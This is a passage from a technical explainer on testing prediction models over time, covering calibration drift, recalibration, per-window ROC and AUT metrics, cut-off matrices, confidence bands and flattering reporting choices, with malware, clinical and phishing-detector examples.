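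The researchers nonetheless found no significant loss of net benefit, a measure that subtracts false alarms from true ones at an exchange rate set by the threshold $p_t$:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}$$

At a threshold of 2.67%, one false alarm counts as 0.027 of a detected case. The 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients, if all were false, would count as much as missing about 1.5 cases of sepsis. Nurses who answer the alerts might weigh false alarms differently. The calibration shift may also come from the labels. The hospitals identified sepsis and delirium from discharge codes, which change with coding practice, but identified kidney injury from laboratory values.

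Ranking can also worsen over time. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, trained kidney-injury models on 2010 and 2011 data from a Kansas hospital and compared them with models refitted on each later year up to 2017. The refitted models' advantage in AUC grew steadily as the original training data aged, to as much as 0.051.

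### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration, which Liu tried on click predictions, leaves the model itself alone. In the version known as Platt scaling, the developer fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to recent cases with known outcomes and replaces each predicted risk $p$ with a new one, $p'$:

$$\text{logit}(p') = \alpha + \beta\,\text{logit}(p)$$

A developer with few recent cases can change $\alpha$ alone. In the surgery example, adding −0.69 to every logit turns the predictions of 50%, 20% and 10% into 33%, 11% and 5.3%, and the hospital would then monitor 300 patients instead of 1,200. Temperature scaling changes only $\beta$.

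As long as $\beta$ is positive, recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so the ROC curve does not change. Recalibration could correct the thirst model's slope of 0.58, but the model's AUC on those patients would remain 0.881. For the same reason, recalibration could not restore the discrimination that the Kansas models lost.

Recalibration also cannot separate patients to whom the model gives the same risk. Suppose a formula gives 10% to two equal groups of heart patients, and better care has cut the true risk to 4% in one group only. Recalibration would give everyone 7%, which is correct on average but too high for one group and too low for the other. Something like this happened in heart surgery, where the weight of individual risk factors changed over time. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* that such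 models need regular refitting or continuous updating.

A correction can also go out of date. The original EuroSCORE's overestimation grew over time, so scaling its predictions to match mortality at the start of the series would have left them about twice as high as observed mortality by the end. EuroSCORE II's overestimation was stable, so a constant adjustment would have worked fairly well.

A report should therefore show calibration both before and after recalibration, with the dates of the outcomes used for the correction. The first set of figures shows how the model performs if nobody maintains it, and the second shows the error that remains after correction. Either set alone can mislead. For example, the German sepsis models overestimated risk from the outset because the developers trained them on one case for every five controls, while only about 1.5% of patients at one hospital had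 sepsis. That sampling alone would make the predicted odds about 13 times too high, regardless of any change over time. The researchers published curves from before and after Platt scaling, so readers can distinguish this error from the later shift.

The second set of figures has to come from cases newer than those used for the correction. If a developer fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the test cases and then measures calibration on the same cases, the intercept will be 0 and the slope 1 for any model. Zhan and colleagues had only 152 later patients and reported no recalibrated results for them. They wrote that any corrected version would need testing on future patients.

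## ROC curves and statistics for each period

Van Dijk and colleagues evaluated EuroSCORE II in three-month windows, which let them distinguish a constant error from a growing one. Reports should also give sensitivity, F1 and ROC curves for each window. ROC curves need more care because researchers combine them in several ways, which can give different results.

### Per-window and cumulative figures

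A per-window figure uses only the cases from one window. A cumulative figure uses all the test cases up to that point. In this example, each window has the same number of malicious files, and the share that a detector catches falls by ten percentage points from each window to the next.

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in this window | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
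| Cumulative sensitivity | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

By the fifth window the detector misses half of the malware, but its cumulative sensitivity is still 70%. Sudden failures are even harder to see in the cumulative figure. If a detector catches 90% of malware for eleven months and 40% in the twelfth, its cumulative sensitivity only falls from 90% to 86%. Each new month also counts for less than the one before, so the same failure lowers the figure less the later it happens.

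Pendlebury and colleagues recommend per-window figures for this reason. They accept a cumulative line for showing a smoothed trend, but warn that it can mislead on its own if some windows contain few cases. Small windows also make per-window figures noisy. Their rule of thumb is to make windows as short as possible while keeping at least 1,000 apps in each, which gave them monthly windows. At 10% malware, 1,000 apps include only 100 malicious ones, so sensitivity for a month of that size still has a standard error of about 5 points. The last three months of their data had fewer apps, which they say explains part of the fall in scores at the end of 2016. Printing the number of positives and negatives beside each score lets readers give such months less weight.

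### Area under time

Researchers comparing many detectors usually want one number for each. Pendlebury and colleagues proposed the area under time (AUT), which is the area under the plot of per-window scores:

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{f_1}{2} + f_2 + f_3 + \dots + f_{N-1} + \frac{f_N}{2}\right)$$

Here $f_k$ is the score in window $k$, for example F1, and $N$ is the number of windows. The formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results. A detector that is perfect in every window has an AUT of 1. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 give an AUT of (0.85 + 0.75 + 0.65 + 0.55) ÷ 4 = 0.70, the same as a constant score of 0.7. The next table adds two other patterns with the same AUT.

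| Scores in five windows | AUT | Mean | Worst window | Slope per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 | −0.12 |

AUT can't distinguish a detector that is steadily declining from one with a single bad window, though a company should retrain the first and, for the second, start by finding out what happened that month. AUT would also still be 0.70 if the values in the first row were reversed, rising from 0.5 to 0.9. It differs slightly from the mean because the first and last windows count half as much as the others. This matters with five windows, since a collapse in the last window lowers AUT by only half as much as one in the middle, but the effect is small with 24 monthly windows.

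The worst window and the slope supply some of the missing information, but both have faults. The worst of many windows looks bad even if nothing has changed. If a detector's true sensitivity is 70% throughout and each of 24 months has 100 malicious files, chance alone will usually produce a worst month of about 61%. The slope assumes a steady trend. In the last row, a straight line through the five scores predicts 0.35 for the next window, although the last three scores were all 0.55. The slope is also imprecise when there are few windows. If each window's score has a standard error of 5 points, the slope has a standard error of 1.6 points per window when fitted to five windows and 0.15 when fitted to 24. Pendlebury and colleagues left the use of the slope to separate detectors with similar AUTs for future work.

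### TESSERACT's reversal

In TESSERACT's out-of-time test, DREBIN performed better for the first few months, but the neural network that uses the same inputs (later called DeepDrebin) performed better over two years. The averages of 0.64 and 0.58 given earlier for that test are AUTs. Pendlebury and colleagues suggested that a company unable to retrain could use DREBIN for the first few months and then switch to the network.

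Part of the network's lead came from not tuning the share of malware in the training data. When they tuned it for each detector, using only data from before the cut-off, the gap narrowed to 0.65 for the network against 0.62 for DREBIN. Updating DREBIN had a larger effect than choosing between the two detectors. When they labelled the 1% of each month's apps that DREBIN was least certain about and retrained it, its AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.71, using 709 labels over two years. Labelling all 71,988 apps raised it to 0.82. They did not try these updates on the network, so the experiment doesn't show which detector would be better with regular retraining.

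The extended version of the study, with four years of later apps, reversed the result again. The table gives the AUT for each test year and the number of quarters in which each detector led.

| Test year | DREBIN | DeepDrebin | Quarters led by DREBIN | Quarters led by DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 3 | 1 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0 | 3 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 3 | 0 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 4 | 0 |
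| All four | 0.50 | 0.49 | 10 | 4 |

The other two quarters were ties. DREBIN is ahead after one year, DeepDrebin after two, and DREBIN again after three and four. The result therefore depends on the length of the test, and a sensible length is the time the company expects to go without retraining. Pendlebury and colleagues withdrew the general claim that the network is more robust, and recommend computing AUT over several shorter periods as well as the whole test. The four-year averages are about 0.5, but in the final quarter of 2018 DREBIN scored 0.14 and DeepDrebin 0.13.

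Even the two-year comparison is less certain than it looks. The extended study reports DeepDrebin's AUT over the first two years as 0.62 in one table and 0.64 in another, while DREBIN's is 0.61 in both. DeepDrebin's two figures differ by 0.02, which is the gap the study uses to mark a notable lead.

### The matrix of cut-offs and windows

All of these figures come from models with one cut-off, the end of 2014, so they can't separate the age of the model from the difficulty of each year's cases. Holzinger and Colletti deal with this by training a model at every possible cut-off and arranging the scores in a matrix:

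$$M_{ij} = \text{performance on period } j \text{ of the model trained on all data up to period } i$$

Cells with $j = i$ are in-period tests, and cells with $j > i$ are out-of-time tests. Cells with $j < i$ show whether a newer model still handles older cases that were held out of training. In the following invented example, sensitivity falls by 5 points for each year of the horizon, and every model does 10 points worse on 2023 malware because it was unusually hard to detect.

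| Training data ends | Tested on 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 90% | 85% | 70% | 75% |
| 2022 | | 90% | 75% | 80% |
| 2023 | | | 80% | 85% |
| 2024 | | | | 90% |

The models in each column are tested on the same cases, and each extra year of model age lowers the score by exactly 5 points. The in-period scores on the diagonal (90%, 90%, 80%, 90%) show that 2023 was the hard year. The top row alone doesn't separate these two effects, so it suggests a collapse in 2023 and a partial recovery.

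Columns from real data are harder to interpret. Holzinger and Colletti train each model on all data up to its cut-off, so newer models have more training data as well as more recent data. Giving every model the same number of years of training data would remove the difference in amount but require discarding old cases.

They also average the cells at each horizon $h$ to show how fast a model decays:

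$$F(h) = \text{mean}_i\; M_{i,\,i+h}$$

They say this separates the horizon from the difficulty of any one period, but it only partly does. In the example, the averages for horizons of zero to three years are 87.5%, 81.7%, 75% and 75%. Decay seems to stop after two years because the two-year average includes the hard year 2023 and the only three-year cell doesn't. Long horizons always have few cells, all from early cut-offs.

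Holzinger and Colletti's main decay score subtracts the average of all cells with $j > i$ from the average of the diagonal. The score depends on the number of periods, because with $K$ periods and no empty cells, the average horizon is $(K+1)/3$. This is 35 years for their 104 years of yearbook portraits and 3.5 years for their 20 half-years of Amazon reviews. The large convolutional network's 13.7-point loss on portraits is therefore an average over very long horizons.

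Every cell also has the same weight, however few cases it contains. The in-period accuracies for the 2012 cut-off are all multiples of 1/190, which is what five training runs tested on 38 portraits would produce. With so few portraits, an accuracy of 74% has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance may explain part of one frozen encoder's 17.5-point gain from 2012 to 2013. Nearly every model did better on 2013 than on 2012, probably because all of them were tested on the same few hard portraits from 2012.

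A full matrix can take a lot of computing, about 660 hours on graphics processors for the three datasets. Researchers who can't train models for every cut-off can choose a few that share test windows, because comparing models on the same test window (a column of the matrix) separates the age of a model from the difficulty of a period.

### One ROC curve for each window

Researchers can draw a ROC curve for each matrix cell as well as reporting a single number. For a fixed model, the clearest plot has one curve per window, coloured by horizon, with a mark on each curve for the frozen threshold. Lower curves mean that the model is ranking cases less well. If the marks move along the curves but the curves themselves do not change, the scores have shifted.

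Each curve also needs a band showing how much of its movement could be due to chance. The band usually comes from the bootstrap. For a window with 1,000 cases, this means drawing 1,000 cases at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, and plotting their ROC curve. After many repetitions, the spread of the curves indicates how much the result depends on which cases happened to be in the window.

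Macskassy and Provost (2004), in *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves*, tested whether bands built in this way contain new curves as often as they should. They trained a decision tree on 1,000 cases from a forest cover dataset, built 95% bands from 1,000 bootstrap curves, and counted how many of 1,000 new curves stayed entirely inside the bands. Each curve used 12,500 test cases.

| How the band is built | New curves entirely inside a 95% band |
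|---|---|
| Interval for sensitivity at each false-positive rate | 31–43% |
| Interval for sensitivity at each threshold | 0.2–42% |
| Whole curve shifted by a fixed distance | 96% |
| Fixed margins from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 97% |

The first two methods do badly because they calculate 95% intervals at 100 separate points, and a curve has to stay inside all of them at once. The fixed-distance method shifts one copy of the curve up and to the left, and another down and to the right, until 95% of the bootstrap curves lie completely between the two copies. Macskassy, Provost and Rosset (2005), in *ROC Confidence Bands*, recommend it because it does not assume that scores follow any particular distribution. However, it needs a large test set. In the 2004 experiment, only 82% of new curves stayed between the two copies with 1,250 test cases, and 47% with 625.

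The Kolmogorov–Smirnov margins need no resampling and can be calculated in advance. The vertical margin is $\pm 1.36/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of positive cases, and the horizontal margin uses the same formula with the number of negatives. For a month with 100 malicious and 900 harmless apps, the margins are 14 percentage points of sensitivity and 4.5 percentage points of false-positive rate. This band is too wide to assess false-positive rates below 1%, so a detector that operates in that range needs intervals calculated from its counts of false alarms and missed cases.

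These bands also assume that new test cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. A band from repeated random splits makes the same assumption, and it shows sampling noise within one period and sometimes variation in training. The company's malware detector from the first section caught 60 of 100 malicious files in-period, and resampling those files would give sensitivities mostly between 50% and 70%. With 10,000 malicious files, the range would narrow to about 59–61%, but it would be no better at predicting the following year's sensitivity, which was 30%.

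The spread between windows is more informative. Suppose monthly sensitivities have a standard deviation of 8 points, and resampling within a month gives a standard deviation of 5 points from chance alone. The detector's true sensitivity then varied from month to month with an estimated standard deviation of $\sqrt{8^2 - 5^2} \approx 6$ points.

### Averaging and pooling curves

Researchers with twelve monthly curves often want to show one. Hogan and Adams (2023), in *On Averaging ROC Curves*, compare three ways to do it:

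- Vertical averaging takes the sensitivity of each curve at the same false-positive rate and averages them.
- Threshold averaging, which Tom Fawcett proposed, applies the same threshold to every window, then averages the sensitivities and false-positive rates separately.
- Pooling puts all the cases together and draws a single curve, so larger windows count for more.

They argue that the choice should follow how people will use the classifier. Vertical averaging suits a company that resets its threshold each month to keep the same false-positive rate. Macskassy and Provost repeat Fawcett's objection that in practice nobody controls that rate directly. A company that keeps its threshold fixed controls only the threshold, so threshold averaging describes its results better. Software tutorials offer little guidance, since according to Hogan and Adams, one for the ROCR package uses threshold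 averaging for cross-validation results and one for scikit-learn uses vertical averaging for the same task.

The choice of averaging method can change the result considerably. Suppose the detector's scores in two windows of equal size follow the bell curves of the earlier section, with malicious files 3 units above harmless ones, but every score in the second window is 1 unit higher. The two ROC curves are identical, with an AUC of 0.983. At a false-positive rate of 1%, vertical averaging gives a sensitivity of 75%. Threshold averaging gives 65% because it applies the same threshold to both windows. The threshold with an average false-positive rate of 1% has a rate of about 0.1% in the first window, where it detects 47% of the malware, and 1.9% in the second, where it detects 82%.

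AUC shows the same effect. Pooling compares every malicious file with every harmless one, including files from different windows. With equal numbers in each window, a quarter of the comparisons fall into each of these rows:

| Malicious file from | Harmless file from | Distance between the curves | Chance that the malicious file scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | Window 1 | 3 | 0.983 |
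| Window 2 | Window 2 | 3 | 0.983 |
| Window 1 | Window 2 | 2 | 0.921 |
| Window 2 | Window 1 | 4 | 0.998 |

The average is 0.971, lower than the AUC of either window. If 90% of the malicious files come from window 2 and 90% of the harmless files from window 1, the last row accounts for 81% of the comparisons, and the pooled AUC rises to 0.994, higher than either window's. If the malicious files come mostly from window 1 and the harmless ones from window 2, the pooled AUC falls to 0.933. Each window's own AUC is the same in all three cases.

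The pooled 0.971 is a fair description of one threshold applied to both windows, but it is wrong as a measure of how well the detector ranks the files it receives in a given month. The 0.994 is more misleading because much of it comes from the date, as happens when researchers take malware and harmless apps from different periods. A single AUC for a whole test year is normally pooled, so any change in base rate that coincides with a shift in scores will distort it.

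Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, discuss the corresponding problem in cross-validation, where each fold has its own model and different models' scores may not be comparable. They point out that papers and software packages calculate AUC across folds in incompatible ways, and that combining the results hides oddities in individual folds. Hogan and Adams cite work by Parker and colleagues showing that pooling across folds can make AUC much too low. The time-window example shows that the error can go in either direction.

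Averaging the AUCs of the separate windows avoids the problem. It gives 0.983 in all three cases, and the area under the vertically averaged curve always equals this average. But the average does not show that scores moved by a full unit, so a report also needs the delivered false-positive rate of each window.

### Seeds, test cases and cut-offs

A band or error bar is only useful if readers know what varied to produce it. Three things can vary, and each affects the score separately:

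- Random seeds change the model that comes out of training on the same data.
- Test cases change when researchers resample a window.
- Cut-offs change both the training data and the horizon of each window.

Repeating only the training seed, the easiest of the three sources of variation to repeat, can give a false sense of precision. Suppose the seed contributes a standard deviation of 3 points and the other two sources contribute 5 and 6. Together they give $\sqrt{9 + 25 + 36} = 8.4$ points. Averaging ten seeds reduces this only to 7.9, yet an error bar calculated from the seeds alone would be about 1 point. The effect of the seed also depends on the period. The Wild-Time mortality model varied much more between runs on later data than on in-period data, so researchers should measure the variation on later windows. Holzinger and Colletti averaged five seeds for portraits and three for text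 without testing for significance, and they advise readers to trust the patterns between families of models more than the exact ranking.

When test cases come in groups, such as malware families or repeated visits by one patient, the bootstrap should resample whole groups. Resampling single files from a family of 200 near-identical ones treats them as 200 independent pieces of evidence and makes the confidence band too narrow.

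Windows are not independent either. If a new malware family evades a detector in March, it will probably still do so in April. When neighbouring windows have a correlation of $\rho$, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, $N$ windows carry about as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. Twenty-four months with a correlation of 0.5 count as eight. The cells of a cut-off matrix are even more closely related, because cells in a row share a model, cells in a column share test cases, and neighbouring rows share most of their training data. A matrix with 300 filled cells does not provide 300 results to average.

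### Comparing models window by window

When two models are tested on the same windows, the same hard months lower both scores, so the difference between their scores varies much less from window to window than the scores themselves. Across the 16 quarterly AUTs in the extended TESSERACT study, DREBIN's scores range from 0.14 to 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.17, and DeepDrebin's vary slightly more. The quarterly difference between the two has a standard deviation of only 0.04.

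| Method | DREBIN's average lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated | 0.011 | 0.06 |
| Taking the difference in each quarter | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Taking the difference and allowing for correlated quarters | 0.011 | about 0.02 |

The last row matters because each detector's lead lasted several quarters. The differences in neighbouring quarters have a correlation of about 0.5 (a rough estimate, since it comes from only 16 values), so the 16 quarters are worth about five independent ones. Four years of data therefore can't show that either detector is better on average. There is stronger evidence that the lead switched, because DeepDrebin was behind in three of the first four quarters and then ahead by up to 0.09 in the next three.

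Pairing also removes most of the effect of differences in base rate. Pendlebury and colleagues let the share of malware vary between 8% and 12% from month to month. For a detector with 50% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, going from 8% to 12% raises F1 by nearly 0.02, about as much as the gaps between the detectors they compare. Both detectors receive the same apps each month, so a change in base rate affects their scores in much the same way and largely cancels when a tester subtracts one score from the other.

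The same approach can compare two models within a single window. The tester draws a bootstrap sample of cases, scores both models on it, records the difference in performance, and repeats. Separate bands around the two ROC curves can overlap even when one model outperforms the other in nearly every sample, so overlap does not show that the models perform equally well.

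## Choices that can flatter a result, and what to disclose

A developer who runs a sound out-of-time test still decides which cut-off to use, how long to test for and what to compare the model with. Each decision can make the published result look better, even if every number in the report is correct.

### Cut-offs, horizons and missing periods

Yao and colleagues openly picked the Wild-Time cut-offs that gave the largest gap between in-period and later scores. A developer selling a model can also choose the cut-off, but has an incentive to pick one that makes the gap look small. Scores differ between cut-offs partly by chance, so the best of several tends to look good even if the model is no better at that cut-off. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the best one exceeds the mean by the following amounts on average.

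| Cut-offs tried | Best score above the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

If results vary across cut-offs with a standard deviation of 6 points, a developer who tries five cut-offs and publishes the best result will overstate the typical one by 7 points on average. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many cut-offs the developer tried.

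A short test period also flatters a result. A one-month test of Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector would have shown almost none of its decay. The figure would have been correct for that month but useless to a company planning to run the detector for a year.

Leaving out a bad period can matter even more. Without the 2012–13 season, the typical error of Google Flu Trends in Kandula and Shaman's study would have been about 0.6 percentage points instead of 1.1.

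Some exclusions are reasonable. Guerra and colleagues used only the last part of Theia, one of their intrusion-detection datasets, because the software that generated its activity had changed configuration earlier in the recording. That change was a fault in the experiment that a detector in use would not meet. A flu service, however, has to cope with winters of heavy media coverage of flu, so excluding one is harder to justify. Developers should give the reason for every exclusion and, where possible, also report the score with the excluded period included.

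### Tuning on the test period

Developers can also inflate a result by testing many versions of a model on the same test period and reporting the best score. Suppose 20 versions of a detector all have a true sensitivity of 70%, and the developer tests each one on the same 100 malicious files. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points, so if the versions' errors were independent, the best score would average about 79%. Versions of one detector usually miss many of the same files, which reduces this effect. With a correlation of 0.75 between their scores, the best score would still exceed the true sensitivity by about 4 points on average, which is larger than many published differences between models.

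Choosing the threshold after seeing the test results can have a much larger effect. Guerra and colleagues built an intrusion detector called Theseus and froze its threshold using validation data. Its average F1 on Theia was 0.25. When they tried other thresholds on the test period, F1 rose to 0.62 at 60% of the frozen value. They could not have known to make that adjustment before the test, so they kept 0.25 as the main result and presented 0.62 as a check on how much the threshold mattered.

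### Old baselines and selected datasets

A new model can beat an old one simply because it was trained on newer data, as Zhang and colleagues' refitted kidney-injury models did. A new method trained on recent patients could show a similar gain over a formula from 2011 even if the method itself added nothing. For a fair comparison, both models need the same training data, cut-off and rule for setting the threshold.

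Guerra and colleagues did this for three published detectors. They also added a simple baseline, a list of the program names and paths seen in training, which flags any process not on it. At the frozen thresholds, the list had a higher average F1 than every trained model on all four main datasets. On Theia, the list scored 0.27, Theseus 0.25, and the best published detector 0.10, so without the list Theseus would have looked clearly best.

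Guerra and colleagues reported results for Theseus on all four datasets. Showing only Theia would also have made Theseus look better. Its average precision there, a measure of the area under the precision-recall curve, was 0.55, six times that of the best published detector. On each of the other three datasets, at least one published detector did better than Theseus.

### A perfect score on 120 later patients

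An out-of-time test can be misleading even when it appears to follow the rules. Shu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and internal validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, predicted which patients with chronic kidney disease would start dialysis. They had records of 400 patients at a hospital in Wuhan, 138 of whom started dialysis. They trained a random forest on 280 patients admitted in 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 120 admitted in 2024. The test AUC was 1.000, and the model correctly flagged every patient who started dialysis and wrongly flagged one who did not.

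The published F1 of 0.985 implies that only 32 or 33 of the 120 patients started dialysis. By the 3/n rule, a model that catches 33 out of 33 could still miss up to 9% of such patients. One false alarm among the other 87 patients is compatible with a false-positive rate from 0.03% to 6%. Van Calster and colleagues cite rules of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller group.

The evidence on ranking is stronger. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a model with a true AUC of 0.994 would rank this many patients perfectly only about one time in twenty. But real patients are less uniform. If 3% of dialysis patients had a form of the disease that the model could not recognise, a sample of 33 would include none of them 37% of the time.

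A larger sample from the same records would not remove the other doubts:

- The team recorded outcomes only up to 31 December 2024. Half of the patients who started dialysis took a year or more to do so, so a patient admitted in November 2024 who started the following spring counts as a negative.
- The outcomes of the training patients run to the same date, which means that some were not yet known at the cut-off.
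- The split rests on an assumption that the records were in order of admission.
- Doctors decide on dialysis partly from the same kidney measurements that the model uses. Shu and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the perfect score, along with the small test set.

A simpler explanation may be that the dataset contains every patient twice. In the paper's table of patient characteristics, 49 of the 50 patient counts are even, including the counts of men, smokers and people with diabetes in each group. Chance would almost never produce that, but duplicating every patient would. Test patients could then also have been in the training data, and a near-perfect score would be no evidence about new patients. The counts can't prove that patients were duplicated, and the hospital does not publish the data.

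Another table in the paper gives an AUC of 1.00 for every subgroup in which anyone started dialysis. The subgroups add up to all 400 patients, including the training cases, so these AUCs do not confirm the 2024 result.

### Datasets without dates

Out-of-time tests are impossible on many public datasets. Only 15 of the 53 drift-prone datasets in the review by Rubachev and colleagues had usable timestamps. In Tabzilla, a collection of 36 datasets, 12 needed a split by date, but none allowed one.

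They also found leaks in 11 of the 100 datasets they examined, caused by errors in data preparation, near-duplicate cases or unsuitable splits. Two of the 11 cover electricity markets and bike-rental demand, where cases close in time depend strongly on one another. Researchers kept using the faulty datasets partly because the field has no common procedure for withdrawing them.

A researcher who uses one of the other 38 datasets can only disclose that the dates are missing. The data's publishers are better placed to add them. If exact dates would threaten someone's privacy, a month number counted from the start of collection would usually be enough to order the cases.

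### What reporting guidelines ask for

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for reporting prediction models in medicine. Under the checklist, researchers should state when they collected the data and when follow-up ended, how they divided the data, and how the training and test data differ. They should also explain how they chose any thresholds and justify the sizes of the training and test sets separately. Abstracts should include the number of patients and outcome events. The dialysis paper's abstract gives the perfect score but omits the size of the test set, which was 120 patients.

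Collins and colleagues state that the checklist does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. A study that used only a random split could therefore satisfy every item. The checklist covers differences in performance between hospitals or countries, but has no item for differences between months or years.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging whether a study's results are biased. Several of its 18 questions about evaluation would expose faults described in earlier sections. For instance, assessors check whether the inputs would have been available when the model was used and whether the researchers avoided leakage. They also check the interval between measuring the inputs and the outcome, which is a problem in the dialysis study. None of the 18 questions mentions testing on data from a later period.

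Many studies omit even basic information. In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026) checked 53 studies that each developed a model and tested it on outside data. They used the 2015 TRIPOD checklist for conventional statistical models and TRIPOD+AI for machine learning models.

| Information fully reported | Conventional models | Machine learning |
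|---|---|---|
| Dates of data collection | 10 of 31 | 3 of 22 |
| Justification of sample size | 0 of 31 | 0 of 22 |
| Differences between training and test data | 1 of 31 | 2 of 22 |
| Performance, with its uncertainty | 5 of 31 | 0 of 22 |

Only one of the 53 studies split its data by time into development and internal test sets. The table is a harsh measure, because a study counted as reporting an item only if it reported every part of it, and all the studies were published before TRIPOD+AI.

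Other reviews found uneven reporting. *Quality assessment of the MRI-radiomics studies for MGMT promoter methylation prediction* found that 19 of 26 brain-tumour studies reported their key dates. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* covers 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care. Of these, 64 reported an AUC, 38 reported calibration and three evaluated a model prospectively, on patients who arrived after the study began. There is little evidence that guidelines alone change reporting habits. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* describes a check of abstracts from two 18-month periods. Fewer than one in five gave a confidence interval, and the share did not rise between the periods.

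### The case against heavier requirements

Some journals require every paper that introduces a model to include an external validation, which is a test on new patients from another place or time. Van Calster and colleagues question this requirement because it may encourage researchers to look for one favourable setting and report only that. They would rather see more extensive tests of a smaller number of promising models.

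Small studies cannot supply much detail. A hospital with 33 dialysis cases in a year has fewer than three a month, so monthly sensitivities would be almost entirely noise. Large studies are limited by computation instead. Rubachev and colleagues cut one dataset from 10.6 million cases to 228,000 to make tuning practical, and repeating the work at several cut-offs would multiply the computation.

Some data is also confidential. *Gaps in AI-Driven Pharmacokinetic Property Prediction for Early Drug Development* (Tomin, Bodaghi-Namileh and colleagues, 2026) reviews 54 studies that predict how the body absorbs, distributes and removes drugs. Outsiders could not freely obtain the data or tools used in 24 of them, so other researchers often cannot check the results. Drug companies have trained models together without showing one another their compounds, and Tomin and colleagues suggest that similar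 projects could build shared test sets.

These are good arguments against demanding more tests, but weaker ones against describing the tests that a developer has already run. The following facts take up little space and rarely expose confidential cases:

- the dates of the training, validation and test data, and when the outcomes became known;
- how many cut-offs, versions and thresholds the developer tried on the test period;
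- for each window, the number of positives, negatives, missed cases and false alarms;
- any period left out, with the reason;
- the date on which each baseline's training data ends.

A small hospital can report counts by year instead of by month. A security company may reasonably withhold which attacks it missed, since attackers would benefit from knowing, but still publish the number.

### One detector, reported twice

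Suppose a bank trains a new phishing detector on emails up to the end of 2024 and sets its threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It tests the detector throughout 2025, in windows of 400 phishing and 40,000 legitimate emails. It also tests its current filter, which was trained on emails up to the end of 2022, and a copy of that filter retrained on emails up to the end of 2024. For simplicity, all three produce the same number of false alarms in each window.

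| 2025 | New detector, sensitivity | False alarms | Current filter, sensitivity | Retrained filter, sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Feb | 93% | 40 | 68% | 92% |
| Mar–Apr | 89% | 44 | 66% | 87% |
| May–Jun | 60% | 48 | 55% | 62% |
| Jul–Aug | 83% | 120 | 63% | 80% |
| Sep–Oct | 79% | 72 | 61% | 76% |
| Nov–Dec | 74% | 76 | 59% | 71% |

The bank had also trained the new detector with two earlier cut-offs. It caught 74% of phishing emails in 2023 with a cut-off at the end of 2022, and 69% in 2024 with a cut-off at the end of 2023.

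A flattering report could read:

> The bank tested the detector on emails that arrived after its training data ended. From January to April 2025 it caught 91% of phishing emails and wrongly flagged about one legitimate email in 1,000. The current filter caught 67% of the same phishing emails.

A candid report would read:

> The bank trained the detector on emails up to 31 December 2024 and tested it on all of 2025 without changing the model or the threshold. It caught 1,912 of 2,400 phishing emails (80%). Sensitivity fell from 93% in January and February to 74% in November and December, with a low of 60% in May and June. The threshold was set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but the actual rate was 0.17% over the year and 0.30% in July and August. When trained with two earlier cut-off dates, the detector caught 74% and 69% of phishing emails over the following year. The current filter,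 whose training data ended in 2022, caught 62% in 2025. After retraining on emails up to the end of 2024, it caught 78%, so newer data accounts for most of the new detector's advantage.
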